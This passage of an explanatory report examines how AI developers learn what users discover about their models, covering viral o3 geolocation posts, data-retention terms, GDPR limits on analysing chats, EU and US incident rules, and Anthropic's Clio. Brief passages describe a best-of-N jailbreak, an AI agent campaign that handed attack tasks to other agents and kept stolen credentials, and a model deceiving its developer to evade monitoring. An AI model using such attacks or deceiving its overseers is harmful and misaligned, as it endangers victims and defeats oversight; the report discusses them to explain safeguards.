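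So OpenAI had known of the ability and the danger since 2023. At most, users discovered how precise it had become, and even that is less clear than the posts suggested. Journalists found at the time that o3 was not much better than GPT-4o. A year later, for *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Goedecke ran o3 on 200 photos, mostly of roads and landscapes. It got within 25 kilometres on 58 of them, and its median error was 83 kilometres. OpenAI's description from 2023 would still have been roughly true for photos like these.

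A model can be useful to a stalker even if it is wrong most of the time. *Not Where You Think* (2026) reports that its method costs about 12 cents a photo with GPT-5 mini, so trying a thousand photos would cost about $117. A system card that reports only what a model can usually do may leave out the cases that matter most for privacy.

The posts also spread a technique that probably didn't work. Piper had built up a very long prompt by asking o3 how it could have avoided each mistake, and she thought the prompt improved the results a lot. In Goedecke's test, the median error was 102 kilometres with her prompt and 83 with a plain request. The difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the prompt helped. The test cost him about $15 and took about six hours of distracted work. He also found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did worse than o3, with median errors of around 160 kilometres. Users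 are unlikely to post that a newer model has lost an ability, because few of them will try the same photos again.

People were posting about o3's talent within a day of the model's release, but Goedecke writes that nobody noticed it for two weeks, until Piper's post. His mistake is easy to make, and a developer whose staff see only viral posts would make it too.

### Which discoveries people post

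People post striking successes far more readily than failures. Suppose a thousand people each give a model one photo, and it locates 100 of them. If half of the people with a hit post it, and 2 percent of those with a miss do, there will be 50 posts about hits and 18 about misses. Nearly three quarters of the posts will show a success, although the model failed nine times out of ten. Readers who reported all their attempts with o3 described more mixed results. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, one reader reports that o3 identified the exact resort in Costa Rica but placed a photo of Buffalo, New York, 5,500 kilometres away in South Wales.

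Complaints are biased in the opposite direction, because hardly anyone posts that Claude worked normally today. Anthropic's changes to the effort setting show how confusing complaints can be. It lowered the setting after some users complained, then raised it again after others did. In between, it displayed notices about the setting, but most users left it at medium. They may have been content or may not have noticed.

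The people who post are also a narrow group. In both of Anthropic's cases, many of the complaints came from programmers. Someone who used Haiku 3.5 through another company's app in August 2025 may not have known that the app used Claude, and would have sent any complaint to that company. Staff who search only in English will miss faults that appear in other languages, though there seem to be no published figures on how many they miss.

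Scammers, and people whose prompts give them an advantage at work, have good reason to post nothing or to share their methods only in private chats. Public posts therefore reveal more about what curious people try than about what determined people do. Users also don't post about failures they haven't noticed, and Sheahan's models found some faults in the logs that users seemed unable to notice.

### What a post has to contain

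A post like "Claude got dumb this week" gives an engineer little to investigate. A usable post needs the same details as an early tester's report, such as the exact prompt and the number of tries, plus the name of the product. Details like these would have narrowed the search in the Claude Code case. Naming the product would have helped because the API worked normally throughout. The effort setting would have distinguished the first change from the others, and a mention of leaving the session for an hour would have pointed almost directly to the memory bug.

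Settings can also affect how capable a model appears. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, found that he had to switch off ChatGPT's memory because the model otherwise used his earlier conversations as clues. When a post includes the model's own account of how it succeeded, that account is less informative than it seems, because models readily make up explanations of their reasoning.

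Posters often leave out the number of tries, and so do the engineers who check their claims. In the worst hour of August 2025, an engineer who sent one request to Sonnet 4 with the same odds as everyone else had an 84 percent chance of missing the routing bug. With ten independent requests the chance would have been

0.84^10 ≈ 0.17.

Staff can ask the user for any missing details. It is often most useful to ask how many other attempts they made and what happened in them. If the post describes a fault, staff can also ask the user to send the conversation through the feedback command, though some will refuse because the command also sends their code. If the details seem credible, staff can pass the lead to someone who will try to reproduce it.

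### Public posts and privacy

A public post can still be personal data. Under the European Union's data protection law, a company needs a legal basis to collect posts along with the names of the people who wrote them, just as it would for private messages. Engineers usually need the prompt and the answer but not the name, so staff can leave the name out when they pass on a lead. Photos need more care because a picture posted to show off o3 may reveal where the poster or a friend lives, and every copy in a bug tracker makes that a little easier to find.

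Many chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. Piper shared a transcript of o3's reasoning, which let readers examine its answer. Such a link is more useful to a developer than a screenshot because it shows what came before the striking answer. But in summer 2025, ChatGPT conversations that users had shared turned up in Google's search results, some with intimate details. Those users had ticked a box that made their chats discoverable, but many apparently hadn't expected strangers to find them, and OpenAI removed the option. A developer's staff could have read the same chats through an ordinary web search. They would do better to use only links that people have themselves posted as examples, and to ask before copying anything personal.

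## Which conversations a developer keeps and may examine

Most people never post about what a model did for them, so the conversation log on the developer's servers is often the only record of a discovery. The user's type of account mainly determines whether the developer may look at that log. If an engineer found a clever way to prompt Claude, Anthropic's chance of noticing would depend on whether the engineer used a personal plan, an employer's plan, the API or Amazon's cloud.

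### Personal accounts

Developers can see the most on personal plans. OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it and then normally erases it within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A chat from last year may therefore still exist when somebody realises it contained a discovery.

OpenAI lets a limited number of authorised staff and contractors open conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support or troubleshoot, handle legal matters, and improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons. Staff can still open an opted-out user's chats to track down a fault, so OpenAI is probably more likely to learn about failures from these chats than about new abilities.

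Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chooses a different period, and human reviewers read some of them. If the user turns off the "Keep activity" setting, Google stores new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. Google says this setting doesn't control whether it turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services, so it could presumably still study, in aggregate, how people who have opted out use Gemini.

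Anthropic changed its rules in August 2025, when it asked people on personal plans to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had until 8 October, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). The choice covers new chats and old ones that the user resumes. If a user agrees, Anthropic may keep that data for up to five years.

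Anthropic has since narrowed the wording. In October 2025 it said only that it would retain these users' data for up to five years. The current version, *How long do you store my data?*, describes data "in a de-identified format" in its training pipelines, meaning that Anthropic has removed the information linking it to a person. An old chat in this form could show staff what a model once did, but they couldn't ask the user how many other attempts had failed.

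Permission to keep a chat also doesn't mean that every employee may read it. Anthropic studies usage with Clio (renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026), which reports only summaries of groups of conversations. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises that employees who use Clio for research don't see raw conversations. A separate version for safety work lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

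### Businesses, API customers and other companies' clouds

Developers usually promise business customers more control over their data. OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from its business, education and healthcare plans or from the API unless the organisation chooses to share them. Anthropic also needs an organisation's explicit permission to train on its data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* adds that the company may only anonymise a customer's data for research if the contract allows it. For work and school accounts, the customer's administrator controls Gemini's activity settings, not Google.

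Both OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete API logs within 30 days, which is short for a fault that takes weeks to recognise. The first of the three Claude bugs of summer 2025 began on 5 August, and Anthropic published its full explanation on 17 September. By then, under a 30-day limit, API conversations from almost the first two weeks of the bug would have been deleted.

With zero data retention, the developer stores nothing after the model answers. OpenAI offers this to API customers it approves, along with a weaker option that keeps their content out of the abuse logs but lets product features store it. Even with zero retention, a few features, such as stored conversations and fine-tuning, may keep data because they can't work without it. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report.

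Many companies get Claude through a cloud provider, not directly from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that when customers use Anthropic's strongest models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the stored conversations stay with Amazon or Google. For Claude Fable 5.1, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, keeps prompts and answers for human safety review and doesn't require customers to share them with Anthropic. The reviewer who reads a strange conversation may therefore work for Amazon, and Anthropic will hear of it only if Amazon passes it on.

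The table shows the main terms in late 2026. Google's date from October and apply to personal use of the Gemini app.

| Company | Conversations | Retention period | Training by default | Who may read them | Exceptions for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, personal plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Yes, with an opt-out | Authorised staff and contractors, for four purposes | Longer if security or the law requires it |
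| OpenAI | API | Abuse logs up to 30 days | No | OpenAI, to enforce its policies | Longer if needed to prevent harm |
| OpenAI | API with zero data retention | None, apart from some features | No | Nobody at OpenAI | Possible child abuse images |
| Anthropic | Claude, personal plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years for training | Only if the user allows it | Nobody doing research with Clio; a few safety staff can trace results to accounts | Flagged chats up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
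| Anthropic | Team, Enterprise and API | API up to 30 days; saved chats until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days | No | As for personal plans | As for personal plans |
| Anthropic | Fable and Mythos models, for customers who otherwise have zero retention | 30 days | No | A few approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag | Longer for flagged content |
| Google | Gemini with "Keep activity" on | 18 months, unless the user changes it | Yes | Human reviewers, including contractors | Reviewed chats up to 3 years |
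| Google | Gemini with "Keep activity" off | 72 hours | No, unless the user sends feedback | Human reviewers, to protect Google, users and the public | Some data longer, for security and abuse prevention |

A court can also order a developer to keep logs it would normally delete, although OpenAI told users that one such order didn't change its rules on training.

### Models that require retention

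Until June 2026, a business with zero data retention could use Anthropic's newest models without letting Anthropic store anything. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data storage for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and customers who refused had to stay with other Claude models. By November, the rule applied to versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

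Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In one kind of jailbreak, called best-of-N, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1 percent chance, an invented figure, the probability that at least one of 300 gets through is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

A safeguard that checks each request and then discards it can't connect the 300 attempts. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described the same problem with the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

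Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. On 1 September Anthropic announced a system that would let customers store the logs themselves, and promised eligible customers zero retention until the system was ready.

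Willing's title overstates the change, because Anthropic didn't drop the requirement for everyone. When Fable 5.2 came out in November, 30 days was still the default. The exception covers eligible customers' own internal business applications, and AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers it only until 31 December 2026.

OpenAI used the dispute to present itself as the company that would keep offering zero retention, but its terms allow exceptions. After giving written notice, it can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a specific customer. It may then keep that customer's conversations in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep the conversations that its software flags and have staff read them.

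### What researchers can't see

The usage figures in the original 2024 Clio paper exclude business and API customers. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also published analyses of API traffic in its Economic Index reports. Its safety runs include some API traffic, but none from organisations with zero data retention.

A research pilot in 2026 covered fewer kinds of customer, using only conversations from personal plans. Anthropic let three outside groups choose questions for Clio to answer about these conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that groups at Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations in the Claude app, and METR received results from about 250,000 in Claude Code. METR's sample came only from people who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

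METR's sample covered a period in April and May that included the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare how people worked before and after it. This is a promising way to look for new abilities. But the sample excluded programmers on their employers' accounts and anyone on a personal plan who had refused to let their conversations be used for training because their code was confidential. If the new model was best at working on large, private codebases, METR could easily have underestimated the change.

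Much of the most skilled use probably happens in the excluded groups. Stripe's migration of 50 million lines of code, for example, is the kind of work that companies do under business contracts. Suppose, with invented figures, that business and API customers have a fifth of all conversations and that each of these is five times as likely as a personal one to contain a discovery. Their share of all discoveries is then

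(0.2 × 5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.56.

A study of personal accounts would miss more than half of the discoveries, and a larger sample wouldn't help. The share missed could really be much lower, since people like Liam Price make discoveries on ordinary subscriptions. Developers don't seem to have published any figures on this, and they would need access to the excluded conversations to produce good ones.

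### Confidentiality against safety

Business customers have good reasons to refuse to let a developer keep or examine their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or reports on drug safety. Their own staff have the training and clearance to review such material, and Anthropic's reviewers don't qualify. A company that lets another firm store sensitive data may also have to tell all its customers and update its contracts. Cognition and Factory, which sell coding agents, may have another reason to be careful, since Anthropic sells one too.

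Anthropic's strongest argument is that customers can be victims as well as suspects. It has seen criminals steal companies' credentials for its models, which is hard to notice without comparing an account's traffic over time. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Checking each request separately could miss most of this activity.

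This is a convincing case for letting software look for attacks across conversations, but it doesn't justify reading customers' work to learn about useful prompts. If an accountant at a bank discovers a better way to use Claude to reconcile accounts, nobody is in danger, and the bank can decide whether to tell Anthropic.

### Automated checks that report only flags

OpenAI and Anthropic have both developed systems that look for patterns across conversations without showing the text to their employees. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure, or are stored on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software compares related conversations and raises an alert if they look dangerous together. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns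 only its category and severity. The customer can choose to show OpenAI more if it wants to appeal.

Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026. The customer keeps its logs in its own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of recent traffic. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it sends the customer's security team a report that contains no prompts or answers. In both systems, the developer's software has to read the conversations to find anything, so customers still have to trust the developer's promise about what the software sends back.

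Somebody also has to sort real attacks from false alarms. Suppose a million sessions include ten attacks, and the software catches nine of them but wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. The security team will get about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than one in a hundred is real. The customer's staff can sort them well because they know which projects are legitimate. But a bank, for example, can't tell whether the same odd pattern has appeared at other banks. OpenAI might notice a sudden rise in one category of alert across its customers. Anthropic may find this harder, since its alerts go to the customers, and the cloud company runs the checks on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud.

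Both systems, like tests before release, look for kinds of misuse that someone has already defined, which limits what a developer can learn from them about user discoveries in general. An alert marked "cyber, high" shows OpenAI that something happened but doesn't describe any new technique the user found. A harmless new ability won't raise an alert.

A developer could use the same arrangement to check something more useful, such as whether the model had completed a kind of task that the customer's logs show an older model repeatedly failing. The software could send back only a count for each broad type of task and leave out any type that too few customers had tried. Neither company seems to offer this. Some customers would refuse because even a count might reveal what they are working on, but others might agree in return for a discount or early access to the next model. Their contracts can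 already permit Anthropic to do anonymised research.

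## What data protection and AI law forbid and require

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can forbid an analysis of chats that a developer's own terms would allow. AI law, by contrast, gives developers of the most capable models a reason to look at chats, because they are expected to keep monitoring those models after release.

### The GDPR's rules for chat logs

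The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. A chat log usually qualifies, since the developer can connect it to an account. Whoever decides why and how to use the data, known as the controller, needs a legal basis for each use, including searching or summarising logs.

A developer could ask every user for consent, but many would ignore the question. The main alternative is to claim a legitimate interest, which involves three steps. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, explains in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) how these steps work for AI models. The opinion covers training and running models and has no separate advice on log analysis, but the same steps apply whenever a company relies on a legitimate interest.

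First, the interest has to be lawful, precisely described and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot that assists users and improving threat detection. Second, the processing has to be necessary, so a developer that could learn the same thing in a less intrusive way has to do so. Third, the developer has to weigh its interest against its users' interests. This depends largely on what users can reasonably expect, and a line in the privacy policy isn't enough to establish that.

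A developer that says it studies chats to improve its products could easily fail the third step. In a July 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that product improvement might be a legitimate interest, but found it "doubtful" that this interest could override those of Meta's users, given the scale of the processing. Meta had been combining data from its own services with data from other companies' websites and apps. A chatbot developer that studies only its own logs can argue that it processes much less data.

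The GDPR also requires a specific purpose for processing personal data (purpose limitation) and no more data than that purpose needs (data minimisation). Purpose limitation is awkward for a developer looking for user discoveries, because it can't name an ability it doesn't yet know about. It can name a field, such as biology, and explain what it will do with the results. It may also have to show that this purpose is compatible with the original purpose of answering the user.

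Stricter rules protect sensitive categories such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Using such data is forbidden unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions. In the Meta case, the court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one chat in 100 mentions the user's health. A random sample of 500 chats will include at least one of these with probability

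1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993.

So if a developer takes the judgment literally, it needs an exception for practically any sample of chats worth studying.

Finally, users can object to processing based on legitimate interest, for reasons specific to their situation. The developer then has to stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The EDPB suggests that developers also offer an unconditional opt-out in advance, which would help them in the third step. But an opt-out from training doesn't necessarily cover this kind of analysis, so developers should tell users which of the two an opt-out covers.

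### When a summary counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a developer that turns chats into anonymous summaries can keep those as long as it likes. On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft on how to tell whether data is anonymous, the *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It contains three tests:

- **No record isolation.** The data has no combination of details that is unique to one person. Several people on a street may be wearing black suits and several may be walking dogs, but perhaps only one is doing both.
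- **No linkage.** Nobody can match a record to information about the same person from somewhere else.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to work out something about a particular person that could affect them and that general knowledge wouldn't reveal.

Removing the name from a chat often isn't enough to make it anonymous. A woman who mentions her rare illness, her job at a small museum and her recent divorce may be the only person who fits that description. Her writing style might also identify her, as Kelsey Piper's did to Claude. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification even cheaper, and it warns companies not to assume that nobody will bother to try.

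Summaries are safer, but their totals can still expose people. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company's six engineers earn €550,000 between them, and an internal report gives €480,000 for the five in one team. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Two usage reports could expose a user in the same way if the groups they covered differed only by that user.

Data can also be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. In *Anonymous to whom*, the law firm Slaughter and May regards this as the most significant change from the previous guidance, from 2014. If a published summary is anonymous for its readers but the developer's staff can still trace it to the original chats, the developer must still treat its own copy as personal data.

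Anonymising chats is itself a use of personal data. It needs a legal basis, plus an exception if the chats contain sensitive data, so a developer can't avoid the rules by promising to produce only harmless totals. The EDPB also tells companies not to call data "de-identified" if people can still be identified from it. Anthropic uses that term for the chats it stores for training, but the term alone is not proof that the chats would pass the three tests.

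It isn't certain that passing is enough. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), by lawyers at Sidley, points out that the draft is firmer about this in some places than in others. The EDPB may settle the wording in the final version.

### What regulators and courts have ordered

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service in late April, after publishing more about how it used personal data and giving Europeans a form to object to training on their data. The order probably changed what developers do with logs more than any later action by European regulators.

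The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Court of Rome suspended the decision on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The annulment also cancelled a public awareness campaign that the Garante had ordered OpenAI to run.

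OpenAI won on jurisdiction because a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority in that base's country, which for OpenAI is now Ireland. The court therefore never examined whether OpenAI had broken the rules, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The judgment leaves open whether developers have a legal basis for training on chats or searching them, and it makes the Irish authority's view more important. That authority had asked the EDPB for the 2024 opinion because Europe's regulators had no common position.

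The Chinese company DeepSeek told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The order changed little about how a developer may study logs, but it showed that European regulators can act against a developer that has no office in Europe.

South Korea's case against DeepSeek dealt more directly with prompts. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025 while the country's privacy commission investigated. The commission found that the company had sent users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, without the users' consent, and had given them no way to refuse the use of their prompts for training. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and added an opt-out, and downloads resumed on 28 April. A developer that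 wants an outside firm to analyse its Korean users' chats now has good reason to get the necessary permissions first.

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times, which is suing the company over copyright, had argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. The order covered personal ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API traffic, but not customers with zero data retention. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

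These orders gave OpenAI's researchers nothing new to study, since the company stored the preserved logs separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. But they weakened OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. They also gave developers a reason to store less, because a court can't order a company to hand over logs that it lawfully never kept.

### Europe's plan to change the rules

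In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. One clause would recognise developing and running AI as a legitimate interest, but companies would still have to weigh it against users' interests and limit the data they use, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*. The package would also narrow the definition of personal data.

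European data protection authorities opposed the new definition in February 2026 and saw no need for the clause on AI (*Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they feared that companies would look for loopholes in a narrower definition. On 21 October the member states agreed on their own position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) but accepted the idea of a clause on AI.

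Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that developers already rely on legitimate interest for training and that lawyers dispute whether they may. The clause would settle that part of the dispute. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), objects that it creates "massive loopholes". That seems too strong if the balancing test survives, because a developer could still fail it. It is less clear whether "operating" a model would include searching old chats to find out what the model can do.

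None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to decide its position in February 2027, and then has to negotiate with the member states. Until any changes take effect, developers have to comply with the existing GDPR.

### What the EU's code asks developers to monitor

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek aren't listed, so they must show in some other way that any model these duties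 cover complies. The Commission's power to enforce the duties was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Signatories promise post-market monitoring, which means gathering information after release about what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. The full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives eleven examples of methods:

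- collecting feedback from users
- offering reporting channels, which may be anonymous
- providing forms for reporting serious incidents
- running bug bounties
- setting up community evaluations and public leaderboards
- talking often with the people a model affects
- watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use
- supporting research by academics, civil society, regulators and independent researchers
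- logging inputs and outputs and analysing metadata in ways that preserve privacy
- gathering information about breaches of the model's terms of use, and the incidents that follow
- monitoring things that outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden reasoning

Signatories must consider these methods but don't have to use all of them. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can't normally delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

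This list includes almost every way a developer can hear about user discoveries, so a signatory would find it hard to defend having no bounty, no feedback form and no analysis of its logs. But signatories promise to monitor only for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They don't have to learn about useful discoveries, such as a better way to prompt a model for accounting.

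If a discovery shows that a model's capabilities are materially different from what the signatory assumed in its safety report, the signatory has to update the report. It generally has to update the reports for its most capable models every six months regardless.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

US state laws may give a developer only days to tell the authorities when its model contributes to serious harm. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027.

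| Rules | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
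| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Most of these duties start when harm occurs, so a user who merely shows that a model can do something dangerous won't usually trigger them. California makes an exception by including in its list of critical incidents a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A user could come across such deception before anyone got hurt.

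The EU code's deadlines for reporting an incident run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that doesn't look for incidents will therefore have fewer to report, which is a good reason for the code to require monitoring as well.

Reporting also conflicts with deleting logs early. The code requires the final report on an incident to analyse its causes, including the inputs people gave the model. A developer that deleted the chat after 30 days may be unable to supply them. The code's drafters recognised that such information often gets lost and want signatories to start tracking it before an incident occurs. A developer could keep flagged chats for longer, but keeping every chat just in case would be hard to reconcile with data minimisation.

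### May a developer search European chats for new biological abilities?

A developer might tell regulators that its new model can't guide a beginner through a difficult laboratory procedure, then want to search a month of European users' chats for signs that the model can. The search is probably lawful if it is narrow and aimed at detecting danger, but chats about health seriously weaken the developer's case.

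The developer should leave out business customers' chats, because it normally handles them on the customers' behalf and has no right to use them for its own purposes. For personal accounts, it should write down its purpose before it starts. "Finding dangerous biological abilities that our tests missed, in order to correct our risk assessment" is much easier to defend than "understanding how people use the model for science". The developer also needs to explain why that purpose is compatible with the reason it collected the chats. The EDPB's 2024 opinion did not address compatible purposes, so lawyers have little guidance on this.

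Legitimate interest is the obvious legal basis, and the purpose resembles the EDPB's example of improving threat detection. The developer shouldn't rely on legal obligation alone, which is a separate basis under the GDPR. It could argue that the AI Act obliges it to look for such risks, but the opposing argument is stronger, because the Act never requires anyone to search private chats and the code is voluntary.

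To show that the search is necessary, the developer has to explain why it can't find the answer by hiring biologists to test the model. It could point out that testers already tried and that users bring problems nobody thought of. It also has to limit what people see. Suppose the month contains ten million chats. Software could pick out the 5,000 in which someone describes practical laboratory work, then discard those where the model gave only textbook answers, leaving 100 for a biologist to read with the names removed. Having a biologist read all 5,000 would be much harder to justify.

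Health data is the biggest problem. A search for chats about biology will also find people asking what a mutation means for their daughter's heart, or whether to worry about a test result. Legitimate interest can't justify using these chats. Software could filter them out, but it would have to process them first, and under the Meta judgment one sensitive item may be enough to bring the whole set under the ban on processing such data. Developers can argue that the Meta case involved a company that collected sensitive data on a huge scale to profile people, while they are trying to avoid it. No court seems to have decided whether that difference matters for chat logs.

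The developer could look for an exception instead. Explicit consent would work, but it would limit the sample to volunteers, who are unlikely to include anyone trying to make a pathogen. The GDPR also has an exception for scientific research, but it applies only if EU or national law provides for the research. In April 2026, the EDPB published draft guidelines on what counts as research, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. A company that kept its methods and results secret would probably struggle to qualify. The Commission's omnibus proposal included a new exception for sensitive data that remains in AI datasets despite efforts to remove it, which might help if it becomes law.

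Before searching users' chats, the developer has to tell them about the search and give them a way to object. It should also write an assessment of the risks to users. If someone objects to a search for weapons work, the developer might claim compelling grounds to include their chats anyway, because the search is of little use if anyone can opt out. That argument would be much weaker for a search for harmless abilities.

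Suppose the search finds three chats in which the model did guide a beginner through the procedure. A summary that mentions a student, a particular university and an unusual organism could identify one of the users, and would fail the first of the EDPB's three tests. The developer doesn't need those details to correct its safety report. Its staff can reproduce the result with a new prompt and report their test to the EU's AI Office instead of the student's chat.

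## Summarising usage without reading conversations

Even with permission to study its logs, a developer can have people read only a tiny part of them. Anthropic's Clio system has Claude read a sample of conversations and shows researchers only titles, descriptions and counts for large groups of them. OpenAI instead uses AI models to search conversations it has permission to study for signs that ChatGPT did something wrong.

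### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose an amateur genealogist photographs a page of an Austrian parish register from 1843 and asks Claude to transcribe it. The first attempt gets most of the surnames wrong, so she tells Claude to list every letter it is unsure of, compare each one with similar letters elsewhere on the page, and only then write out the line. This time the transcription is nearly perfect. Anthropic might like to know about the technique she has found, and her conversation happens to be in the random sample for a Clio run.

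Clio first answers a fixed set of questions, called facets, about every conversation. Ordinary code can answer some of them, such as how many messages the conversation contains. For most of the others, Tamkin and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model. One facet was "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" The instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid names and other proper nouns. For the genealogist, the answer might be that the task is to transcribe a handwritten church record. This leaves out her village and her family's name, as intended, but also her trick with the letters, because the question was only about the task.

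A second model turns this answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Answers with similar meanings get similar coordinates. Clio then groups the answers with k-means, a standard algorithm that places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. In this way it looks for centres that make the sum

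Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

as small as it can, where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and cᵢ is the centre nearest to it. Whoever runs the algorithm has to choose k. Clio uses a larger k for larger samples, sometimes many thousands. The genealogist's conversation will probably end up with other people's requests to decipher old letters and wills.

Clio deletes any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts. If her cluster is large enough, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, receives 50 of the answers in it and 50 similar ones from just outside it. It writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words, such as "Transcribe handwritten historical documents", to distinguish the first group from the second. A model then audits the description and title and removes the cluster if they contain private information.

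A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It looks at about 40 related clusters at a time, proposes broader titles for them, removes duplicates and assigns each cluster to the title that fits best. It repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse. A researcher can open a broad heading such as family history, click through to the cluster about old handwriting, and see how fast it is growing or which languages people used.

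So the researcher learns that many people use Claude to read old documents, but not that one of them has found a much better way to do it. Clio can turn up answers that nobody expected, but only to questions that somebody has thought to ask, and a different facet might have revealed the genealogist's method. Tamkin and colleagues mention "What is the user's prompting style?" as a possible question, though they don't report any results for it. It could group the genealogist with other people who make Claude list its doubts first, whatever they are working on.

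### Accuracy and cost

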